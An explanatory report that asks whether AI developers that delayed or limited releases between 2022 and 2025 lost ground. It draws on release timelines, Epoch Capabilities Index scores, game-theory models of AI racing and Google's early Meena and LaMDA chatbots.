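# Did cautious AI developers fall behind? The evidence from 2022 to 2025

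## The developers, the releases and the measures of who was ahead

Between 2022 and 2025, several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) withheld systems they had already built, delayed them, or gave only a few people access, while competitors released similar systems to the public. The reasons they gave for waiting included the harm a system might do and the damage a bad launch might do to their reputations. People still disagree about whether waiting hurt these companies and whether they stayed cautious afterwards. The answer matters beyond these companies because AI developers often say they cannot slow down because of competition.

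Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They write by making that prediction repeatedly. A chatbot lets a person type questions to a language model and read its replies. To turn a raw model into a chatbot, developers train it further, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power on each question. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

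### Seven developers

A frontier developer is a company whose best general-purpose model is the most capable in existence or close to it. This report covers seven companies, though not all of them were frontier developers in every year.

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT, began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama models in these years with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and built its own chatbots mainly on OpenAI's models,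 so it competed for users without needing a frontier model of its own. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund in 2023, also publishes its models' weights.

### The main releases

Dates for 2022 releases, and for all chatbots and image or video generators, are the developers' own launch dates. The rest come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities. Epoch's dates can differ from the public launch by some weeks. For example, Grok 3 reached xAI's subscribers in February 2025, but Epoch dates it to April.

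| Date | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Apr 2022 | OpenAI | DALL·E 2, image generator (limited access) |
| 5 Aug 2022 | Meta | BlenderBot 3, chatbot |
| 15 Nov 2022 | Meta | Galactica, language model for science |
| 30 Nov 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT, chatbot |
| 7 Feb 2023 | Microsoft | Bing chatbot (limited access) |
| 24 Feb 2023 | Meta | LLaMA (weights for researchers) |
| 14 Mar 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
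| 14 Mar 2023 | Anthropic | Claude, chatbot |
| 21 Mar 2023 | Google | Bard, chatbot (waiting list) |
| 11 Jul 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2 |
| 18 Jul 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 (open weights) |
| 4 Nov 2023 | xAI | Grok, chatbot (limited access) |
| 13 Dec 2023 | Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
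| 23 Jul 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1-405B (open weights) |
| 12 Sep 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview and o1-mini |
| 9 Dec 2024 | OpenAI | Sora, video generator |
| 11 Dec 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| 17 Dec 2024 | OpenAI | o1 |
| 26 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (open weights) |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
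| 5–6 Apr 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (open weights) |
| 9 Apr 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | o3 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
| 9 Jul 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |

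### Restraint, and what a developer can lose by it

Release restraint means withholding, delaying or limiting access to a system that already exists. A common form is the staged release, in which a developer gives a small group access first and then widens it in steps. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 this way in 2026 and planned to extend access through a programme for trusted users. Development restraint means slowing or pausing the training of new systems or their use inside the company. The difference affects competition because a company that only withholds a system can keep improving it privately and release it quickly if a rival's actions make that necessary, while a company that stops training has no newer system to release.

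A developer's spending on safety research does not show whether it delays releases. A developer can employ hundreds of safety researchers and still release each model the day it is ready, while one with none may delay a product because its lawyers are nervous. Adding safeguards falls between funding research and delaying releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional protections, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These protections took engineering effort and led the models to refuse some requests, but the companies did not hold the models back. The performance, time or money given up for safety is usually called the alignment tax. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which tests and safeguards must precede training or release, and Bengio and colleagues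 count 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. In a framework, a developer promises restraint under certain conditions, which may never arise.

A developer that waits can lose its capability lead, users, revenue and staff. The capability lead belongs to whoever has the most capable model, whether or not the public can use it. Users may settle on a rival's product and stay out of habit, even after a better model arrives. Revenue depends on how much users pay as well as how many there are. Companies often report it as a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a year. A firm that takes in $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it booked only $5 billion over the whole year. Researchers who want people to use their work may leave for a company that releases it.

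These losses can occur separately. The market leader is the company with the most users or revenue, and it can keep that position for years with the second-best model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the highest-scoring model in June 2024, ChatGPT remained far more widely used. A claim that a developer "fell behind" therefore needs to specify the measure.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

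Capability, unlike users or revenue, has no unit that everyone understands. The most convenient single measure of it is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Developers and outside testers run models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. No benchmark stays useful for long, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near 100% on the easy ones. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

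Epoch borrows the method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, they should score 39% and 59%. ARC-AGI scores therefore separate models near its difficulty much more clearly, but give little information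 about models far above or below it.

Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores. If some of the same models were tested on two benchmarks, their results show which benchmark is harder, and a model tested on only one of them can then be placed on the common scale. The procedure yields a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch reports the average with a 90% interval. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The estimate does not use release dates, training costs or company names.

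Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI noted that, at the time of the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the independent evaluator METR.

In the September 2026 edition, 18 models had set a record since GPT-4:

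| Date | Developer | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed |
| 12 Sep 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
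| 17 Dec 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | OpenAI | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| 7 Oct 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
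| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

OpenAI set 13 of these records, Anthropic three and Google two; Meta, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek set none. The count favors companies that release many variants of one model, and some of the records were set by margins too small to show which model was better. For example, Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, which had held first place for about a year, by a third of a point, while the uncertainty interval around each model's score spans more than six points.

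Published scores also change, because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results come in. An earlier edition put GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 rather than 0.8 behind. Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data, gives a November 2026 record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score comes from a fit that puts GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, so it can't be compared directly with the scores in the table.

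### What the index leaves out

The most serious gap for a study of restraint is unreleased models. Epoch AI has no results, on the benchmarks it runs itself, for models that a company uses only internally, and it gives PaLM and Gopher, two early models from Google and DeepMind, as examples. A developer therefore looks weaker on the index than it is while it withholds its best system. The problem persists. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. Coverage is also poorest at the start of the period. Epoch has extended its estimates back to December 2021 but urges caution with any from before 2023, which include those for the months before ChatGPT's release.

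Which developer led can depend on whether models are dated by announcement or release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Epoch's record table uses release dates, so Gemini 2.5 Pro holds the record for two weeks in between. If the announced version of o3 was about as capable as the released one, OpenAI led in capability throughout, and Google led only among models that people could use.

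Safeguards can lower a score too. Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions when evaluators reached it through Anthropic's programming interface, so they had to either count each refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks. Developers can also make their models look better by tuning them to well-known benchmarks or publishing only flattering results. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Specialised models may score low even when they are very good in their own field.

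The index's independence is also open to question, because Google DeepMind funded the research behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and some of DeepMind's safety researchers worked on that research. Epoch has full rights over the index, however, and the method takes no account of who made a model, so the funding is a weaker reason to doubt the index than the missing models are.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

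Even with better measurement, the sample would be very small. Suppose that three of the seven developers were cautious and four were not, and that caution made no difference to success. A random ranking would put all three cautious developers at the bottom once in 35 times, and at least two of them among the bottom three 37% of the time. A pattern with even one exception could therefore easily be luck. The seven are also not really separate cases, since Microsoft's chatbots ran on OpenAI's models.

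When a company delays a product and a rival gains users, nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay. The company may have lost those users because it waited, or because its product was too poor to win them. Companies sometimes claim to be holding back a system for safety when it does not work well enough, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. A company's position can also influence how cautious it is. A company with a comfortable lead can wait more easily, while one with nothing to lose has a strong reason to publish early, so cautious companies may be more successful even if caution did not cause their success.

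The developers also had very different resources. Google had income from its search business and designed its own AI chips, Anthropic in 2022 was a start-up funded by investors, and DeepSeek worked under American limits on the export of advanced chips to China. If Google recovered from a late start, that is little evidence that a start-up could have. The effect of a delay also depended on when it happened. According to Epoch, the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so a developer that delayed by six months fell roughly 4 points behind in the earlier period and more than 7 in the later one.

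Finally, most accounts of why a company waited, and of what it lost by waiting, come from executives, investors, rivals and aggrieved former employees, who all have a stake in the answer. Their claims about motives can hardly be checked, unlike release dates and prices. Outside inspection helps only as far as the company allows it. When METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to scores for unreleased models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

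## Five readings of the record

With so few companies to compare, people have drawn very different conclusions from the same events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer that holds back loses out in the market. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, thinks a late start matters little. Amodei and his colleagues also hope that safety will attract customers and that rivals will copy it. Critics such as Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, reply that cautious developers kept up only by giving up their caution. The companies may instead have delayed mostly to protect their reputations and existing products, in which case their delays are weak evidence about restraint for the sake of safety.

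### The market punishes restraint

The usual model for this argument is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they could have been. Suppose two developers have each finished a chatbot they doubt is safe, and each can wait or release it. The payoffs below are invented, and only their ranking matters. Developer A's payoff comes first.

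| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. So A does better by releasing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both release and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

Amodei told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic* that his decision not to release Claude in 2022 was comparable to this game. In his view, the market rewards AI companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported that he later called the decision "very commercially expensive". By 2026 the argument had spread well beyond Anthropic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees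 of leading AI companies had signed a petition stating that competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone.

The argument has several premises. Customers must go to whichever company releases first, and stay long enough for the loss to matter. The companies must be unable to make a binding agreement. Each must also prefer a shared delay to a shared release, a premise that is easy to overlook. A company that thinks its product is safe, or that expects to win an open contest, would not accept an offer to wait together. Its cautious rival still loses by waiting, but the two are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

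In a model from the University of Chicago, the pressure to favor speed over safety depends on how many firms compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms divide the same total resources, each spends a larger share of its own on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

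Once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for example, that five equal firms race, and that the winner has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300 and a 60% chance of earning 100 for itself. Winning is then worth 60 − 120, or −60, on average. But a firm that drops out still loses 120 on average, because a rival's AGI is just as dangerous to it. A firm that stays in faces the same average loss but also has expected earnings of 12 from its one-in-five chance of winning. It therefore does better to stay, as long as its departure would hardly change the danger.

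In the Chicago model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Rivals have to know of the commitment and believe it, so a company that quietly withholds a model can't expect this effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about what one firm can achieve. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing developers need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, while a limit on research that all three observe would extend this to 69 months. If only one developer observes the limit, its rivals slow down only partly. Both models are theoretical and concern how fast firms develop new systems, so they apply only indirectly to companies that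 held back finished ones.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* challenges the choice of game. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a developer gains *W* by winning the race with an AI it controls, and the loser loses the same amount. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, which harms both sides by *D*. If the rival has stopped, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* and stopping is worth zero, so building pays only if

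$$q < \frac{W}{W + D}$$

For someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%. Below it, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so each developer needs assurance that the other has stopped.

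By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the shared danger as cancelling out of each developer's decision, so the fear of coming second dominates. The difference is whether a developer could prevent the disaster by stopping. If a rival will build the system anyway, the developer faces the danger whether or not it stops, so the danger gives it no reason to wait. The chatbots of 2022 posed much smaller dangers than a superhuman system out of control, so the prisoner's dilemma describes their release better than the stag hunt does, provided that the companies would have preferred to wait together.

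### A well-funded follower catches up

Pichai gives OpenAI credit for launching its chatbot first and has confirmed that the launch put Google under intense pressure, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He doubts that being first decides who wins. In an interview for TIME's *Sundar Pichai*, he pointed out that Google did not build the first search engine, browser, map service or email service. He had made much the same comparison in May 2024, when he said AI was still in the "earliest possible stages", as The Star's *Google’s Sundar Pichai lays out his AI roadmap* (2024) reported.

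A year later he went further and predicted that all the large AI companies would do well. He thought some of the biggest winners might not exist yet, just as Google did not exist when the internet began in 1983 (Lake, 2025, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won’t be just one winner*).

This is right only if most of the eventual customers are still undecided when the follower arrives, or can easily switch. The follower also needs enough money to match the leader's product and a way to distribute its own. Google was unusually well placed in both respects. Its parent company planned $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, and Google could add AI features to products that billions of people already used.

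But Pichai's examples are all markets where Google succeeded. Google also arrived late in social networking, and in 2019 it closed the consumer version of its network, Google+, which had never come close to Facebook. Even search is an awkward example, because a US judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly there. The ruling, which Google said it would appeal, concerned how the company kept its lead. If a leader can protect its position by means other than quality, a follower can't count on catching up just by building something better.

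### Safety wins customers, and rivals copy it

Amodei wants to change the incentives so that developers are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. He hopes for what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which one company's safety measures put pressure on the others to match them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Perrigo noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, told Perrigo, "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money."

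This depends on customers noticing the difference and caring about it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives a simple model of when that would be enough. In the model, a developer that ignores safety precautions works faster than one that follows them, and developers share the market in proportion to their speed. But if customers find out about the missing precautions, they abandon the product and the careless developer earns nothing.

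Suppose carelessness doubles a developer's speed. Against a careful rival, a careless developer then takes two-thirds of the market if nobody finds out, instead of the half it would get by being careful. If it loses its whole share when discovered, and the probability of discovery is *p*, its average share is (1 − *p*) × 2/3, which is more than half only if *p* is below 25%. Precautions also cost money, which raises the threshold somewhat. In this model, caution can therefore lower or raise a developer's market share, depending on how much time carelessness saves and how often customers discover it.

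An episode from early 2026 illustrates both possibilities. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own military deal within hours. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, which suggests that many consumers approved. But the dispute was over how a customer could use models already on sale, so it is weak evidence about what a developer loses by delaying a release.

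The two halves of the argument also conflict somewhat. If every rival copies a safety measure, the company that introduced it no longer stands out to customers. Amodei could count that as a success for safety, but it would not make Anthropic more money. A rival that copies a voluntary policy also commits itself to very little. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI, told Perrigo that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

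### Cautious developers kept up by giving up their caution

Tegmark thinks this is what happened. All the AI developers "succumb to the incentives", he told Axios, and Anthropic is the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. He also blames the companies for the incentives. He argues that they spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law and avoided the race.

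Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is his best evidence. Under the previous policy, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new one, it will delay a dangerous system only while it believes it has a significant lead. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said rivals had not made the same commitments and the old policy was not helping the company keep pace with them. Amodei has admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

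Other developers moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Tegmark chairs the institute and several of the reviewers share his concerns, so their grades are not neutral, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new policies. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, also describes a steady weakening as profit incentives grew.

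Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new policy in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and that earlier versions of the policy had warned it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

Tegmark's critics could also point to the timing. If cautious developers kept up by giving up their caution, they must have given it up before they succeeded. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ECI score in June 2024, some 20 months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Either the pledge had not slowed the company much by then, or Anthropic had become less cautious in practice long before it changed the policy.

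### The caution was mostly about reputation

The last reading has no advocate as prominent as Amodei or Tegmark, and the best evidence for it comes from Pichai. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* reports him saying that Google had a working conversational AI before ChatGPT, but that its answers could still be dangerous or inconsistent, and that Google's quality standards, particularly for products related to search, ruled out an earlier launch. PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search latency and Google's 180bn bet* quotes him in another interview saying that Google perhaps had a higher bar for "acceptable product quality". Unlike dangerous answers, inconsistent ones are mainly a product problem rather than a safety problem.

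A company can behave this way without caring about safety. Google had hundreds of billions of dollars a year in search revenue to lose if people stopped trusting its answers. OpenAI had no comparable business, so losing people's trust would have cost it far less. A good chatbot might also have drawn people away from the search pages on which Google sold advertisements. Economists call this the replacement effect. An established firm gains less from a new product than a newcomer does because the new product partly replaces the firm's old one.

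The argument is much weaker for Anthropic, which in 2022 had about 50 employees and no established product to protect. It could still have gained a reputation for caution by waiting, and many people in AI safety did see the decision as a sign of sincerity. But a start-up that needed investors would have given up a lot to gain a reputation this way.

### What happens when the leader pauses

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's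 profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate *β*.

In this game the leader may choose to pause while the follower races. The risk depends only on the more capable firm, so the follower adds no danger as it closes the gap, and the leader's pause gives safety time to catch up. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader has lost its advantage but has not fallen behind. Fudenberg and Koh call this pattern pacing.

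Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. The effective hazard *λ* is a single number that summarises the danger of racing from the safety threshold.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | They race, and lasting joint restraint is not stable |
| (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) ≤ *λ* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing and pacing are both stable |
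| *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is stable, and racing regardless of the state of safety is not |

The cutoffs are easiest to understand when the hazard above the threshold is constant. If two firms that are level race instead of pacing, both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), so a hazard smaller than that is not worth avoiding. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its own growth slows and its rival's does not. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together, but neither wants to slow down alone.

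Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in this middle range, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.9. If a leader with a small advantage slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow. It would have earned 0.3448, about 1.5% more, by racing from the start. That small difference is enough to make the leader race if it expects no cooperation. If it expects the rival to start pacing after catching up, it does better by slowing down.

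In the model, then, whether the market punishes restraint depends on what the rival does after it has caught up. Secrecy also matters, because when rivals can see a new AI model only after a delay, a firm that breaks the pattern can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. Withholding a finished AI model creates this delay, so release restraint may make it harder for developers to agree on development restraint.

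Fudenberg and Koh assume away part of the dispute between Amodei and Pichai. Profits in their model depend only on each firm's current capabilities, so customers never stay with a weaker product out of habit. A leader that pauses loses some profit permanently, but a follower earns as much as its rival as soon as it catches up.

### Which readings can be true together

A developer may lose users as soon as a rival launches, as Amodei argues, and win them back later, as Pichai expects. Their claims conflict only if Amodei means that the loss is lasting. Tegmark's criticism fits Amodei's account, because a company that loses customers by waiting has a reason to stop waiting. Kaplan comes close to saying this in explaining the new policy.

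The race to the top is harder to reconcile with a market that punishes restraint, unless different customers want different things. Consumers may take the first good chatbot they find, while a bank may wait for one it trusts. The race to the top could also be consistent with Tegmark's criticism if rivals copied Anthropic's policy and all of them later weakened their versions, so that standards rose for a while and then fell.

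Doubts about motive affect some conclusions much more than others. People could switch to ChatGPT whatever Google's reason for waiting, so Google's experience can show what a developer loses by delaying, even if Google was mainly protecting its search business. It is much weaker evidence about whether companies keep their safety commitments under pressure. If Google waited to protect its reputation and then released a chatbot because waiting had become embarrassing, it did not abandon a commitment to safety.

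### Where the readings part

Six disagreements remain, and evidence could settle or at least narrow each of them.

| Point in dispute | What the disagreement is | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Did developers wait for safety's sake, or to protect their reputation and existing business? | Documents from the time of the decision, and whether companies with no established product to protect also waited |
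| Permanence of the loss | Pichai expects a strong follower to recover, while Amodei's argument is strongest if it does not | The late developer's share of users and revenue some years on, once its models match the leader's |
| Length of delay against length of lead | Can a leader wait without being overtaken, or does any delay cost it first place? | The months between finishing a system and releasing it, compared with the months by which the developer was ahead |
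| Fate of less cautious rivals | If the market punishes restraint, they should have pulled ahead; if safety sells, they should have lost customers | Their models, users and revenue, compared with those of cautious developers with similar resources |
| Cost of safety work | Does it mainly slow a developer down, or does it also make the product easier to sell? | The performance of the same model with and without safety training, and the reasons customers give for their choice |
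| Whether caution survived | Tegmark thinks the developers gave in, while Karnofsky thinks Anthropic adapted as it had always said it might | Whether developers delayed or limited releases again after catching up, which is better evidence than the wording of their policies |

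## Google's unreleased chatbots and its recovery

Google had a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject by January 2020, nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It first opened a chatbot to the general public in March 2023 and took two more years to release a model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google's record is the most direct test of Pichai's view that a late start matters little, although few companies could have spent as much to catch up.

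### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project. His colleague Noam Shazeer said De Freitas "recruited an army of 20% helpers", according to Business Insider (2023). These were employees using the 20% of their working time that Google let them spend on their own projects.

Google's chatbot Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) describes how Google tested it. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, chatted with Meena and several other chatbots and judged whether each reply made sense and was specific. "I don't know" makes sense after almost any question, but it is not specific. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, while people averaged 86%. Mitsuku, which had won a well-known chatbot prize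 four years running, scored 56%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*.

The test did not measure whether the replies were true or harmful. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not offering outsiders a demonstration because it was difficult to make the model safe and unbiased. They added that Google might share the model in the coming months to help other researchers.

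Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-2 in 2019. Google's leaders refused. Fox Business' March 2023 report *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* cites Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, who worked on it until 2020. He said the leaders thought Meena fell short of the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract.

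Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. According to Fox Business, he and De Freitas pressed Google to let outside researchers use it, demonstrate it publicly, and build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demonstration. The public saw only two recorded conversations, one with LaMDA speaking as the dwarf planet Pluto and one with it speaking as a paper aeroplane, which Pichai presented at Google's developer conference in May 2021.

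Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay, without promising to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded a start-up, Character.AI.

Both had left Google by the time it published a full description of LaMDA in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reported that the largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Google had trained it on 1,024 of its own AI chips for nearly 58 days. The model wrote several possible replies to each message. A filter trained on crowdworkers' ratings of some 8,000 conversations discarded the replies it scored as unsafe, and the system chose the best of the rest. The system could also look up facts with a search tool and correct its draft before answering.

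Making LaMDA bigger improved its conversation but did little for its safety. Training on the crowdworkers' ratings helped much more, but Thoppilan and colleagues found in Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) that the model was still far behind people on safety. Known sources supported only 73% of its replies that made claims about the world, which made it an awkward product for a company that people relied on for correct answers. The researchers described LaMDA as a recipe for building products, not a finished product, and called their attempt to measure safety "very early work".

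### AI Test Kitchen, ChatGPT and Bard

Google first released LaMDA outside the company very cautiously, in stages. In May 2022 it announced AI Test Kitchen, a phone app for trying the model. Quartz reported that thousands of Google employees had already tested LaMDA and that the company planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers next. On 25 August Google began admitting small groups of Americans who had applied, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).

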